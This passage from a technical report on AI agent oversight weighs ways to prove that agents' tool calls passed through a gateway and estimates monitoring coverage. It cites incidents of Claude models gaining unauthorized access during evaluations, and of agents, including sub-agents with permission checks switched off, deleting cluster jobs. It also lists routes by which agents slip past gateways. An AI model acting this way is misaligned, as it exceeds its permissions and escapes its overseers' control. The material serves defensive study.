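| It includes a credential that only the gateway holds | Anyone with a copy can do whatever that account may do | Agents can use any other account with the same access |
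| It includes the gateway's signed approval of that exact request | A leaked approval is good for one request, but a leaked signing key is good for all | Agents can use any entrance where the service does not ask for an approval |

The address check takes only a firewall rule or a database setting. An agent on another machine could put the gateway's address on its packets, as the Spoofer volunteers' program did with other false addresses, but it normally could not complete a connection because the service would send its replies to the gateway. The check is weak because an address identifies a machine or a group of machines, not a program. If a router gives the gateway and fifty laptops the same public address, the service will accept requests from all of them.

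A client certificate identifies the gateway by a key instead. In ordinary TLS, only the server has to prove its identity. In TLS 1.3, it does this by signing a hash of the handshake messages with its private key (de Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot, 2020, *A survey and analysis of TLS interception mechanisms and motivations*). A service can demand the same proof from the client. The private key never leaves the gateway, and a recorded signature can't be reused for another connection because every handshake is different. However, the agent may still have a password that works through another way into the service, such as an older port that doesn't require a certificate.

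Taking away the agent's credentials also closes those entrances, as long as they all require a login. This is the strongest of Kodathala's three defences against overlapping tools. It relies on a *credential broker* in the gateway. The agent's request contains only a named placeholder, which the gateway replaces with the real key after authorizing the call.

Moving a key to the gateway does not remove the copies developers have already put in configuration files and scripts, so the company has to issue a new key and cancel the old one. It also has to look for other accounts with the same access, such as the reporting server's in the five-node network. Kodathala's experiments do not test whether an agent can find a second credential. The broker also makes the gateway a more valuable target, and Kodathala accepts that an attacker who fully controls the gateway's host defeats the design.

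A credential shows that the gateway sent the request, but not that it approved this particular one. Kodathala's system signs users' messages rather than tool calls. Each message has a code, computed with the user's secret key, that covers the user's identity, the session, a hash of the text, a single-use number and the time. Every tool call must include the identifier of the latest verified message. If a user asks about customer 4471 and a manipulated agent requests customer 4472, the call includes the same valid identifier as a correct request would, so only the policy can stop it.

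### Approving the exact request

An approval tied to the request itself would catch a change made after the gateway's decision. For the lookup of customer 4471, it could work as follows:

1. The gateway allows the call and computes a hash of its arguments.
2. It signs a short statement with the tool's name, the service's name, the hash, an expiry time and a single-use number, and attaches the statement to the request.
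3. The service computes the hash again from the arguments it received and compares the two.
4. It then verifies the signature, the expiry time and the service's name, and confirms that it has not seen the single-use number before.

If someone changes 4471 to 4472 after step 2, the hashes differ and the service refuses the request. If someone sends the original request twice, the service detects the duplicate by its repeated number.

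The gateway could sign with a secret key that it shares with the service. This is fast, but it lets either side produce a valid approval. Kodathala points out the same drawback in aiAuthZ's message codes, which are proof to the operator but not to an outside adjudicator who distrusts the operator. With a public-key signature, the service needs only the gateway's public key, so anyone who breaks into the service cannot forge approvals.

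*Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)* (Michalak, 2026) proposes a signed receipt much like this. The gateway issues one each time it permits or denies a request, and must store the receipt before forwarding a permitted request. The receipt names the tool and the target service, and includes hashes of the policy and the inputs.

In only one of AgentROA's four possible arrangements, the service itself requires a receipt. Michalak suggests this arrangement, "no receipt, no action", for payments and health records. In the other three, the receipt is a signed record of a request that reached the gateway, and like any signed log it cannot reveal requests that went elsewhere. Michalak lists this gap among the threats. For example, an agent may use a shell command when the gateway covers only MCP servers. Michalak's proposed remedy is to put the gateway at the network's exit or in the layer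 that connects the company's services.

An implementer would have to fill some gaps in the text. The decision procedure gives the agent a reference to the receipt after the call, but the service needs the receipt before the call, and the procedure does not show how the service gets it. The rule against replayed requests, taken literally, would also block every request in a session after the first. The agent receives one signed statement of what it may do, called an envelope, at the start of a session, and the gateway must reject any request that repeats an earlier combination of envelope and session.

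AgentROA is an individual proposal, not a standard. Michalak submitted it as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards. No IETF working group adopted the draft, and it expired in October 2026.

### Marking traffic by process

A laptop may run an approved agent and an unlisted script at the same time, and a network check based on the laptop's address cannot distinguish them. This problem affects employees who use a *split-tunnel* virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic for the company's internal addresses through an encrypted tunnel to a VPN gateway and all other traffic straight to the internet. Sagayam (2026) observes in *ProcRoute* that such a setup usually authorizes the whole device, so any process on it can use the internal routes.

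ProcRoute makes the laptop's kernel mark traffic according to the process that sent it:

1. A controller puts the processes of each approved application in their own *control group*, a Linux feature for managing processes together.
2. When a process opens a connection, an eBPF program looks up its group and marks the connection with the application's number, or with zero if the application is not approved.
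3. A second eBPF program copies the number into a header field of every packet that enters the tunnel. The tunnel encrypts and authenticates the whole packet, so nobody along the way can change the number.
4. The VPN gateway drops every packet marked zero. For the rest, it checks whether that application on that laptop may contact that destination.

The VPN gateway filters traffic by application and address, and does not inspect tool calls. To use ProcRoute for agents, an administrator could allow the approved harness to contact only the tool gateway. The VPN gateway would then drop the script's packets and any packets the harness sent directly to the database.

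Sagayam built a Linux prototype of ProcRoute and tested it on two machines connected by a tunnel. Opening a connection took a median of 93 microseconds, 3.6 more than without ProcRoute. In separate tests on a single machine, ProcRoute blocked all 82 unauthorized attempts to reach internal services and let no unauthorized connection through during 1.2 million attempts made while its policy was reloading. These single-machine tests are weaker evidence about the setup with a separate gateway.

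The mark identifies a group of processes, which is fairly coarse for an agent. Programs that the harness starts will normally stay in its group, so a shell command gets the same mark as an ordinary tool call. ProcRoute also does not control external traffic, so an agent could still call a cloud tool server directly over a connection that never enters the tunnel.

An agent with administrator rights could disable the marking, just as it could disable a kernel sensor. Sagayam excludes such attackers from the threat model. The VPN gateway relies on the kernel at the other end to mark packets correctly and cannot verify this from the packets.

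### Attesting the software

*Remote attestation* is signed evidence, usually rooted in hardware, of what software a machine is running. It could support the VPN gateway's assumption about the laptop, or show a service that it is dealing with an unmodified gateway. The standard vocabulary comes from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an IETF document also known as RFC 9334:

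- The **attester** is the machine whose software is in question.
- **Evidence** is the set of claims the attester produces about itself, such as hashes of the programs it has loaded.
- The **verifier** compares the evidence with known good values and issues a result.
- The **relying party** uses the result to make a decision, such as whether to release data.

Suppose the customer service will give its database key only to an approved version of the gateway. The gateway is the attester and the service is the relying party. When the gateway's machine starts, code in read-only memory measures (hashes) the next program to load, the bootloader. The bootloader then measures the kernel, and the kernel measures the gateway software. Each layer is measured before it runs, so a modified program cannot simply report a false hash of itself. Hardware on the machine protects the key that signs these hashes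 as evidence, and the manufacturer vouches for that key. A verifier run by the security team compares the hashes with those of the approved version.

The gateway can obtain the result from the verifier and present it to the service. Birkholz and colleagues compare this to showing a passport. Alternatively, the service can receive the evidence and forward it to the verifier, much as an employer requests a background check.

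Suppose attestation works perfectly, and the gateway produces fresh evidence every minute on the day agent E makes its ten bulk exports. Every result confirms that the gateway is running the approved software and policy. The gateway handles 990 lookups, but the database answers the ten exports directly. The evidence would have been the same if agent E had sent the exports through the gateway, because the gateway's software would have been the same. The attestation rules out a tampered gateway, but it doesn't show whether 10%, 99% or 100% of requests passed through it.

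Attesting the agent's machine can provide more evidence about routes. If a laptop proves that it has loaded ProcRoute's marking program, or a filter that blocks all traffic except to the gateway, that proof supports a claim about the laptop's traffic. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar use, in which network equipment admits a device only after checking its software. The claim would still depend on the filter having the right rules, and it would not cover laptops that never attest.

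RFC 9334 is an informational document that defines roles and messages but does not specify a protocol that two products could use to communicate. The Internet Society's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* (2026) describes an IETF group that plans to extend an existing protocol, TLS 1.3, so that one machine can check another's integrity before allowing a connection.

### Proof of transit

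Proof of transit is cryptographic evidence that a given message passed through a given node. *Proof of Transit* (Brockners, Bhandari and colleagues, 2020) describes a version for network packets. Each packet carries a running total, and every node on the required path adds a number that depends on its own secret. The last node checks the final total.

The numbers come from Shamir's secret sharing, which hides a secret in a curve and gives each participant one point on it. Recovering the secret takes all the points. The draft's worked example uses three nodes, which could be an entry router, the gateway and a verifier in front of the database. All arithmetic is modulo 53, keeping only the remainder after division by 53.

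A controller chooses the secret curve 3*x*² + 3*x* + 10. Its value at *x* = 0 is the secret, 10. The nodes receive the curve's values at *x* = 2, 4 and 5 as their secret shares. Each packet also gets a random number *r*, here 45, which defines a second curve, 10*x*² + 7*x* + *r*. Every node adds its values on the two curves, multiplies the sum by a fixed constant, and adds the product to the packet's total:

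| Node | Secret share | Value on the packet's curve | Constant | Amount added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry router | 28 | 46 | 21 | 17 | 17 |
| Gateway | 17 | 21 | 48 | 22 | 39 |
| Verifier | 47 | 12 | 38 | 16 | 2 |

The constants make the final total equal to the sum of the two curves at *x* = 0. The verifier knows the secret and reads *r* from the packet, so it expects 10 + 45 = 55, which is 2 modulo 53 and matches the total. If the packet had skipped the gateway, the total would have been 17 + 16 = 33, and the verifier would have rejected it. A random guess would have a 1 in 53 chance of being right, so the actual design uses 64-bit numbers.

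An attacker could copy the random number and running total from an old packet and attach them to a new one that skips the gateway. Brockners and colleagues suggest adding sequence numbers to prevent this, but say that their solution does not currently stop such replays.

The arithmetic has another weakness. In the example, the gateway always adds 48 × (*r* + 46) modulo 53, which is a linear function of *r*. Anyone who knew the prime number 53 and saw the totals before and after the gateway for two packets with different random numbers could therefore calculate what the gateway would add to any later packet. The design keeps the prime secret, but observing more packets could reveal it too.

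Huitema, who reviewed the draft's security for the IETF, also had doubts. *Secdir last call review of draft-ietf-sfc-proof-of-transit-08* rates the draft "Serious Issues" and objects that 64 bits is small for cryptography and that the algorithm looks home-made. Brockners replied in 2021 that Shamir's scheme is well known and that the draft does not modify it. But the scheme's usual guarantee is that it hides a secret from people who lack enough shares. Here the nodes use the same shares for every packet and expose the results, so the guarantee does not settle Huitema's objection.

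The IETF never published the design as a standard. Brockners and colleagues last revised the draft in November 2020, and it has expired. A later proposal, Network Attestation for Secure Forwarding (NASR), aimed to prove which path data had taken, for example to show that a Swiss bank's data had not crossed France. According to *nasr* (2025), a summary of a March 2025 meeting, the responsible IETF director decided not to form a working group because participants had not reached a clear consensus. The IETF's *Network Attestation for Secured foRwarding (nasr)* page lists the effort as concluded in May 2025.

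Even a sound proof of transit would show only that a packet passed through the gateway's machine. Equifax's inspection device, for example, could have added its share to every encrypted packet it forwarded without reading it.

### Middlebox-aware TLS

De Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot warn that an ordinary decrypting proxy has full access to the traffic with little oversight. Their survey covers alternatives in which middleboxes take part in the TLS handshake, so the two endpoints can control what each middlebox may do.

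One such design is *middlebox-aware TLS* (maTLS), which researchers proposed in 2019. The gateway joins the session openly with its own certificate. The agent and the service each authenticate the gateway and agree on a key with it. When the gateway handles a message, it uses one of these keys to compute a code from the message's contents, then attaches the code. The receiver can then verify which middleboxes handled the message, in what order, and whether any of them changed it.

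A customer service that accepted only maTLS sessions that include the gateway would refuse direct connections from agents. The maTLS proof also covers readable messages rather than packets, so it is closer to what an investigator needs than proof of transit is. It would not show that the gateway applied the right policy to those messages. Anyone who stole the gateway's private key could impersonate the gateway, and agents could bypass it if the service also accepted ordinary TLS.

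maTLS remains a research design, and TLS 1.3 does not include it. Adopting it would mean changing the TLS software of the agent, the gateway and the service. De Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot compared the various schemes on 27 criteria and concluded that general-purpose designs for accommodating middleboxes serve no use case well. For a company that controls both its gateway and its database, a signed approval in a request header is probably easier, because it works over ordinary TLS.

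### Services and effects without a check

These methods protect only the services that use them. If the database requires an approval but the email service accepts an ordinary password, an agent with that password can send email without going through the gateway. A company can put a small checking program in front of a service that cannot verify approvals itself, but it must then block every route that bypasses the program. It has less control over outside services. A model provider, for instance, will not check the company's approvals. The company can keep its own key for the provider on the gateway, but an agent could still use an employee's personal account to reach the provider without the gateway.

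Some actions involve no receiving service that could check for proof that they passed the gateway. When a local tool deletes a file on the agent's laptop, for example, only something on the laptop can block the deletion, such as the harness's permission checks or a control in the kernel.

For services that do take part, a proof covers only the message that carries it. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of evidence in their system for agents that configure routers, using 27 sets of observations that looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, contained a substituted record or were out of date. Fixed checks on each record's origin and age rejected all 27, whereas a check of the contents alone accepted all 27. Neither check applies to a change that bypasses the system's interfaces, because such a change leaves no record to examine.

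Data can also leave by another route after a request has passed every check. An agent might retrieve record 4471 through the gateway, with a valid approval for exactly that lookup, and then post the record to an outside website over a direct connection. The database checks the lookup but never receives the post to the website.

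## Combining the evidence into a coverage figure

The database in that example could not count the agent's post to an outside website, but the company's network records might include it. Every outside method misses some agents or actions, so an investigator who wants a coverage figure for a whole organisation has to combine several methods.

| Method | Main blind spot | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
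| Kernel records | Machines without a sensor, and the contents of most requests | Control of the machine |
| Endpoint scans | Agents that run between scans, and machines without the scanner | Device management |
| Network records | Local tool servers, and traffic that never crosses the company's equipment | Control of the network |
| Service audit logs | Actions on other services, and agents that share an employee's account | Identities that distinguish agents |
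| Provider bills | Tool calls, personal accounts and local models | Company accounts |
| Configuration audits | Routes missing from the list, and changes since the audit | A complete inventory |
| Test traffic | Untested routes, and how often agents use the open ones | A good choice of probes |
| Proof carried by requests | Services that don't demand it, and effects on the agent's own machine | The service's settings |

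A second source helps only if it misses agents for a different reason than the first. Suppose a company scans its managed laptops every hour and adds Microsoft Defender's inventory of the same laptops. Defender may find agents that ran between scans, but neither source covers an employee's personal laptop. The customer database's audit log could contain requests from that laptop, but it would miss any agent that never used the database.

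Audits and probes can reveal gaps in the count, such as a group of machines with no filter, but they cannot show how many agents or actions there are.

### Estimating the agents that no source found

Suppose that in one month endpoint scans find 400 agents and network records show 300, with 240 on both lists. Together they identify 400 + 300 − 240 = 460 distinct agents. *Capture-recapture* estimates how many more both sources missed.

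The network records contain 240 of the 400 agents that the scans found, or 60%. If the network records are equally good at finding the agents that the scans missed, then their 300 agents are 60% of the total, and the total is 500. In general, with *n*<sub>1</sub> agents in one source, *n*<sub>2</sub> in the other and *m* in both:

estimated total = *n*<sub>1</sub> × *n*<sub>2</sub> ÷ *m* = 400 × 300 ÷ 240 = 500

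Biologists use this formula, the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. C. G. J. Petersen described the idea in an 1896 study of plaice, and Frederick Lincoln applied it to North American ducks in 1930. Zander, Andrew and Armitage (2014) used a more elaborate version in *Capturing Ghosts* to estimate how many internet addresses were in use, including addresses that did not appear in any of their scans, traffic records or server logs.

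Suppose that 350 of the 460 known agents send all their observed requests through the gateway. Coverage is then 76% of the agents seen (350 ÷ 460) and 70% of the estimated total (350 ÷ 500). The 70% figure is for the case where none of the 40 unseen agents uses the gateway. If all 40 did, coverage would be 78%. If each agent has its own credential, the gateway's log will list every agent that uses it. If all the agents in the log are among the 460, none of the unseen agents uses the gateway.

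The formula also assumes that both sources cover the same period and that the investigator can recognise the same agent in each. If the scans ran in October and the network capture in November, agents that started or stopped in between would shrink the overlap and make the estimate too high. Missed matches have the same effect. A scan identifies an agent by its device, user and program, but a network record may contain only an address. If the investigator failed to match 40 of the 240 shared agents, the overlap would be 200, the estimated total would rise to 600 and coverage would appear to be 58%.

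### Sources that miss the same agents

Under a standard approximation for sampling error, the estimate of 500 has a 95% interval of about 482 to 518, so coverage would be between 68% and 73%. Both ranges hold only if the two sources miss agents independently.

Suppose another 200 agents run on personal laptops at home. The company doesn't manage these devices, so it cannot scan them, and their traffic doesn't cross its network. None of the 200 uses the gateway. They appear on neither list, so the estimated total is still 500. But the real total is 700, so the real coverage is 350 ÷ 700, or 50%.

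The large overlap between the lists misleads the investigator into thinking that few agents are missing. The scans found 400 of the 700 agents, or 57%. If the sources were independent, about 57% of the 300 agents in the network records, or 171, would also appear in the scans. The actual overlap is 240, because both sources work only on managed devices.

This makes the denominator too small and the coverage figure too high. Device management often also affects the numerator, because the software that installs the scanner may also configure the harness to use the gateway. Agents on unmanaged devices are then more likely to be missed by both sources and to bypass the gateway. In the example, coverage is 70% on managed devices and zero on the others. Measuring for longer with the same two sources might narrow the interval, but it would still be around the wrong total.

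Sources can also miss the same agents on managed devices. An agent that runs all day is easy to find in both a scan and a network record, but both can miss a short-lived one, as Agent Detector's scans often missed the intermittent agent. Suppose a company has 250 all-day agents, of which each source finds 80%, and 250 short-lived ones, of which each finds 20%. Each source then finds 250 agents. Even if the sources are independent within each group, both find the same 160 all-day agents and 10 short-lived ones, so the estimated total is 250 × 250 ÷ 170, or about 368, well below the real total of 500.

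The bias can go the other way. If scans mostly find agents on laptops and network records mostly find agents on servers, few agents will appear on both lists. The estimated total will then be too high, so coverage will appear too low.

A source that does not depend on device management can expose the missing 200 agents. Suppose the customer database's audit log identifies 70 agents, and 46 of them are among the 460 that the first two sources found. If the total were really 500, about 64 of the 70 should have been among the 460. Treating the 460 known agents as one source and the database's 70 as another gives a better estimate:

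460 × 70 ÷ 46 = 700

The third list is small, which makes this estimate less precise. The 95% interval is roughly 590 to 800 agents, which puts coverage between 44% and 59%. The estimate also assumes that agents on personal laptops are as likely to use the database as agents on managed devices. If they use it less often, the total is still too low. An investigator with three or more sources can fit statistical models that allow for some dependence between the sources, as Zander and colleagues did, but no model can count a group of agents that never appears in any source.

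### Machines and agencies left out of the total

A dashboard can have the wrong denominator even when its operator knows about every machine. Datadog's Workload Protection, a security product for servers and other computing resources, has a page that measures "coverage" by whether security rules have loaded in Datadog's monitoring program. The company calls this program the Agent, though it is not an AI agent. According to Datadog, a resource appears on the page once the program loads the rules, and disappears within 15 minutes of going offline.

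Suppose a company has 100 servers and the monitoring program stops reporting on ten of them. If Datadog treats those ten as offline, the page will soon list only the other 90. If all 90 pass, the administrator sees a 100% pass rate, although 10% of the servers may have no protection. Removing old entries makes sense for a page meant to show current status, but to measure coverage, the administrator has to compare the page with a separate list of servers that should be running.

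Datadog's *Coverage*, an older version of the documentation, describes separate counts of hosts that do not run the monitoring program, and so "can't be evaluated", and hosts that run it without Workload Protection. Including both groups in the denominator would make the coverage figure more useful. The documentation also advises administrators to start by checking machines that appear fully covered, because silent failures there would otherwise go unnoticed.

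The numerator needs the same care, because two servers can both pass while enforcing different rules. Under the newer documentation, a resource passes if all its rules loaded or were "filtered as expected". A rule can count as filtered because the monitoring program is too old to support it or because someone disabled that type of event.

Two measures of the same program can differ widely, as they do for the US government's EINSTEIN system (formally the National Cybersecurity Protection System), which monitors traffic between federal agencies and the internet. GAO's *Information Security* (2016) found that all 23 agencies required to use EINSTEIN's intrusion-detection sensors had routed some traffic to them, so coverage counted by agency was 100%.

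GAO then looked more closely at five agencies, and four of them reported that some of their traffic did not reach the sensors. The agencies gave several reasons:

- The sensors had limited capacity.
- Some business partners had direct connections to an agency's network.
- Some connections between agencies did not pass through an internet gateway.
- Some communications used encryption.
- Agencies had backup connections that they did not use regularly.

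GAO selected the five agencies by how many incident notifications they had received, not at random, so the four-out-of-five result can't be used to estimate the rate across all 23. It also doesn't measure the share of traffic that the sensors missed. It does show that an agency that has routed traffic to the sensors may not be routing all of it.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which ran EINSTEIN, told GAO that routing was the agencies' responsibility. GAO concluded that unless DHS gave agencies guidance on routing, DHS could not be sure it was seeing all the traffic they intended to send. GAO recommended that DHS work with agencies and internet providers to document secure routing requirements, and DHS agreed.

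The figures for blocking attacks were much lower than those for detecting them. Only five of the 23 agencies received EINSTEIN's intrusion-prevention services, and only one appeared to have fully adopted the service for email. EINSTEIN therefore covered every agency only in the sense that its sensors received at least some of each agency's traffic. It could not stop a malicious email at every agency.

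In a briefing from about the same time, available from NITRD, the US government's program for computing and networking research, DHS reported coverage by traffic and by users instead. It said that the detection sensors monitored about 93% of .gov traffic and that the newer prevention system protected about 47% of .gov users. Neither figure contradicts GAO's. To calculate the 93%, DHS would have needed a separate measure of all .gov traffic.

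### Anthropic's figures for its own agents

AI developers face the same problem with the agents their own employees use. Anthropic has published detailed figures for its monitoring of its employees' agents. The monitors are Claude models that read records of an agent's work afterwards, so they cannot block an action. The figures therefore measure the share of work that a monitor examines, not the share that passes through an enforcement point.

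In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave a separate rate for each kind of traffic. A *completion* is what the model writes in one step, and a *prompt* is the text it reads before writing. The rates apply to "most internal users":

| Traffic | Share examined | What the monitor reads |
|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended thinking, from the most common harnesses | All | Completion only |
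| Completions with extended thinking and signs of tool use | 5% | Completion only |
| Steps with action tool calls, from the most common harnesses | 25% | Prompt and completion |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | Prompt and completion |
| All traffic | A further 0.02% | Prompt and completion |

The monitor that reads prompts also examines everything that the completion-only monitor flags.

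None of these percentages is the coverage of Anthropic's agents as a whole. To combine them, an investigator would need the volume of each kind of traffic. Suppose that 100,000 steps were sampled at 25% and another 900,000 at 0.2%. The monitor would examine 25,000 + 1,800 = 26,800 of the million steps, or about 2.7%, although someone could also quote 25% from the same data.

The coverage figure also depends on whether it counts steps selected, steps read or tasks examined at least once. Anthropic says that the prompt-reading monitor covers the majority of prompts from the most common harnesses, even though it samples only 25% of steps there. This is possible because an agent's task usually takes many steps, and each prompt normally repeats the earlier ones. If a task has ten steps and each has an independent 25% chance of selection, the monitor has a 94% chance (1 − 0.75<sup>10</sup>) of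 examining at least one. If every prompt also contains the full history, the monitor will read an average of 72% of the steps.

Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises it and reports that roughly half of the tokens from agent harnesses reached the prompt-reading monitor at some point. This figure counts tokens, which is yet another unit.

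The August report kept the main sampling rates from April but described what they applied to differently. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the 25% rate now applied to steps from common coding harnesses in which a tool call "might take an impactful action". The April report had referred to action tool calls from common agent harnesses, without limiting them to coding. The new wording may only describe the same practice more carefully. If the category did become narrower, however, the monitor could have examined fewer steps at the same 25% rate. The August report also says that Anthropic excludes some non-coding use from this monitoring, although it logs most of that traffic, and that the extra 0.02% sample is not consistent.

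These figures exclude reinforcement learning (training in which models practise tasks) and most evaluations, which Anthropic said in April the system did not cover. Training had its own monitors. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, announced that the company had expanded its offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agentic use of its frontier models, but gave no percentage. It also acknowledged that the earlier work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties, where Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

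Anthropic's search for such incidents shows that a denominator can be very large and still incomplete. The company scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and on 30 July it reported three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that assesses risks from AI, Anthropic found more transcripts that the automated search used to compile the original list had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Even a perfect monitor run on every transcript in the original list would have missed this incident, because its transcript wasn't on the list.

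Even when a monitor covers an agent's actions, people may not learn of a problem. The April report describes two incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted many jobs on a computing cluster. The first stage of monitoring flagged both, but a later stage, which narrows down the cases for people to review, filtered them out. That stage removed 95% of the flags from the prompt-reading monitor, and researchers reviewed about 50 agent runs by hand each week. Anyone giving a coverage figure for monitoring should therefore say whether it refers to the first automated check or to human review.

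In another incident from the August report, as rud.is describes it, an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive cluster. The agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company discovered the agents because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. These agents belong in the denominator of a coverage estimate, but an investigator could have learned of them only from the cluster's own records or from the damage.

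### Writing a coverage statement

The following coverage statement uses the invented company with 350 agents behind its gateway:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | AI agents that employees use for work, on company or personal devices, excluding agents hosted by outside providers |
| Unit | Agents. An agent counts as covered if all its observed requests crossed the gateway |
| Period | 1 to 30 November 2026 |
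| Sources | Endpoint scans, network records, the customer database's audit log and the gateway's log |
| Result | 350 of the 460 agents found by scans and network records (76%), and 350 of an estimated 700 (50%) |
| Known gaps | Calls to local tool servers, and agents on personal devices that never use the database |
| Uncertainty | A total of 590 to 800 agents, so coverage of 44% to 59%, if the database's log is a fair sample |
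| Who measured | An internal audit team that does not operate the gateway |

The result has two denominators because they serve different purposes. The 76% is based on agents that the security team can name and investigate. The 50% depends on an estimate, but it is closer to what a manager wants to know about the whole company. If coverage were measured in actions instead of agents, the result would also need separate counts of checked, bypassed and prevented actions.

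Known gaps need their own line because missing records look the same as a lack of activity. Mishra and Sharad make this point about logs that label each action with the task a user delegated to an agent. Unless the log's format defines what a missing label means, an investigator cannot distinguish an action that nobody delegated from one whose label the system failed to record. Similarly, if a report lists no agents on personal laptops, it should specify whether anyone searched those laptops. Entering zero when nobody searched would make an unknown look like a favourable result.

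The uncertainty line should include assumptions as well as sampling error. The interval of 68% to 73% from the first two sources was calculated correctly, but real coverage was 50% because both had missed the same 200 agents. An investigator can at least report how the result would change if an assumption were wrong. For example, coverage would fall to 44% if there were 100 uncovered agents beyond the estimated total of 700, and to 39% if there were 200. If the statement also cites probes that all failed to connect, it should apply the upper bound only to the routes and machines sampled, not to the company's traffic.

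The last line matters because the people who run a control usually have an interest in a high figure and may choose which records an outsider receives. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually open about this kind of influence. METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and had access to non-public information about how the companies monitored them. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but they could redact their own non-public information, and any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving its release.

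METR also says that its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced some of its decisions, including how strongly it objected to redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. An outside assessor's coverage statement should likewise disclose who chose the machines and records, whether the organisation could withhold any of them, and whether the organisation could stop publication if the figure was low.
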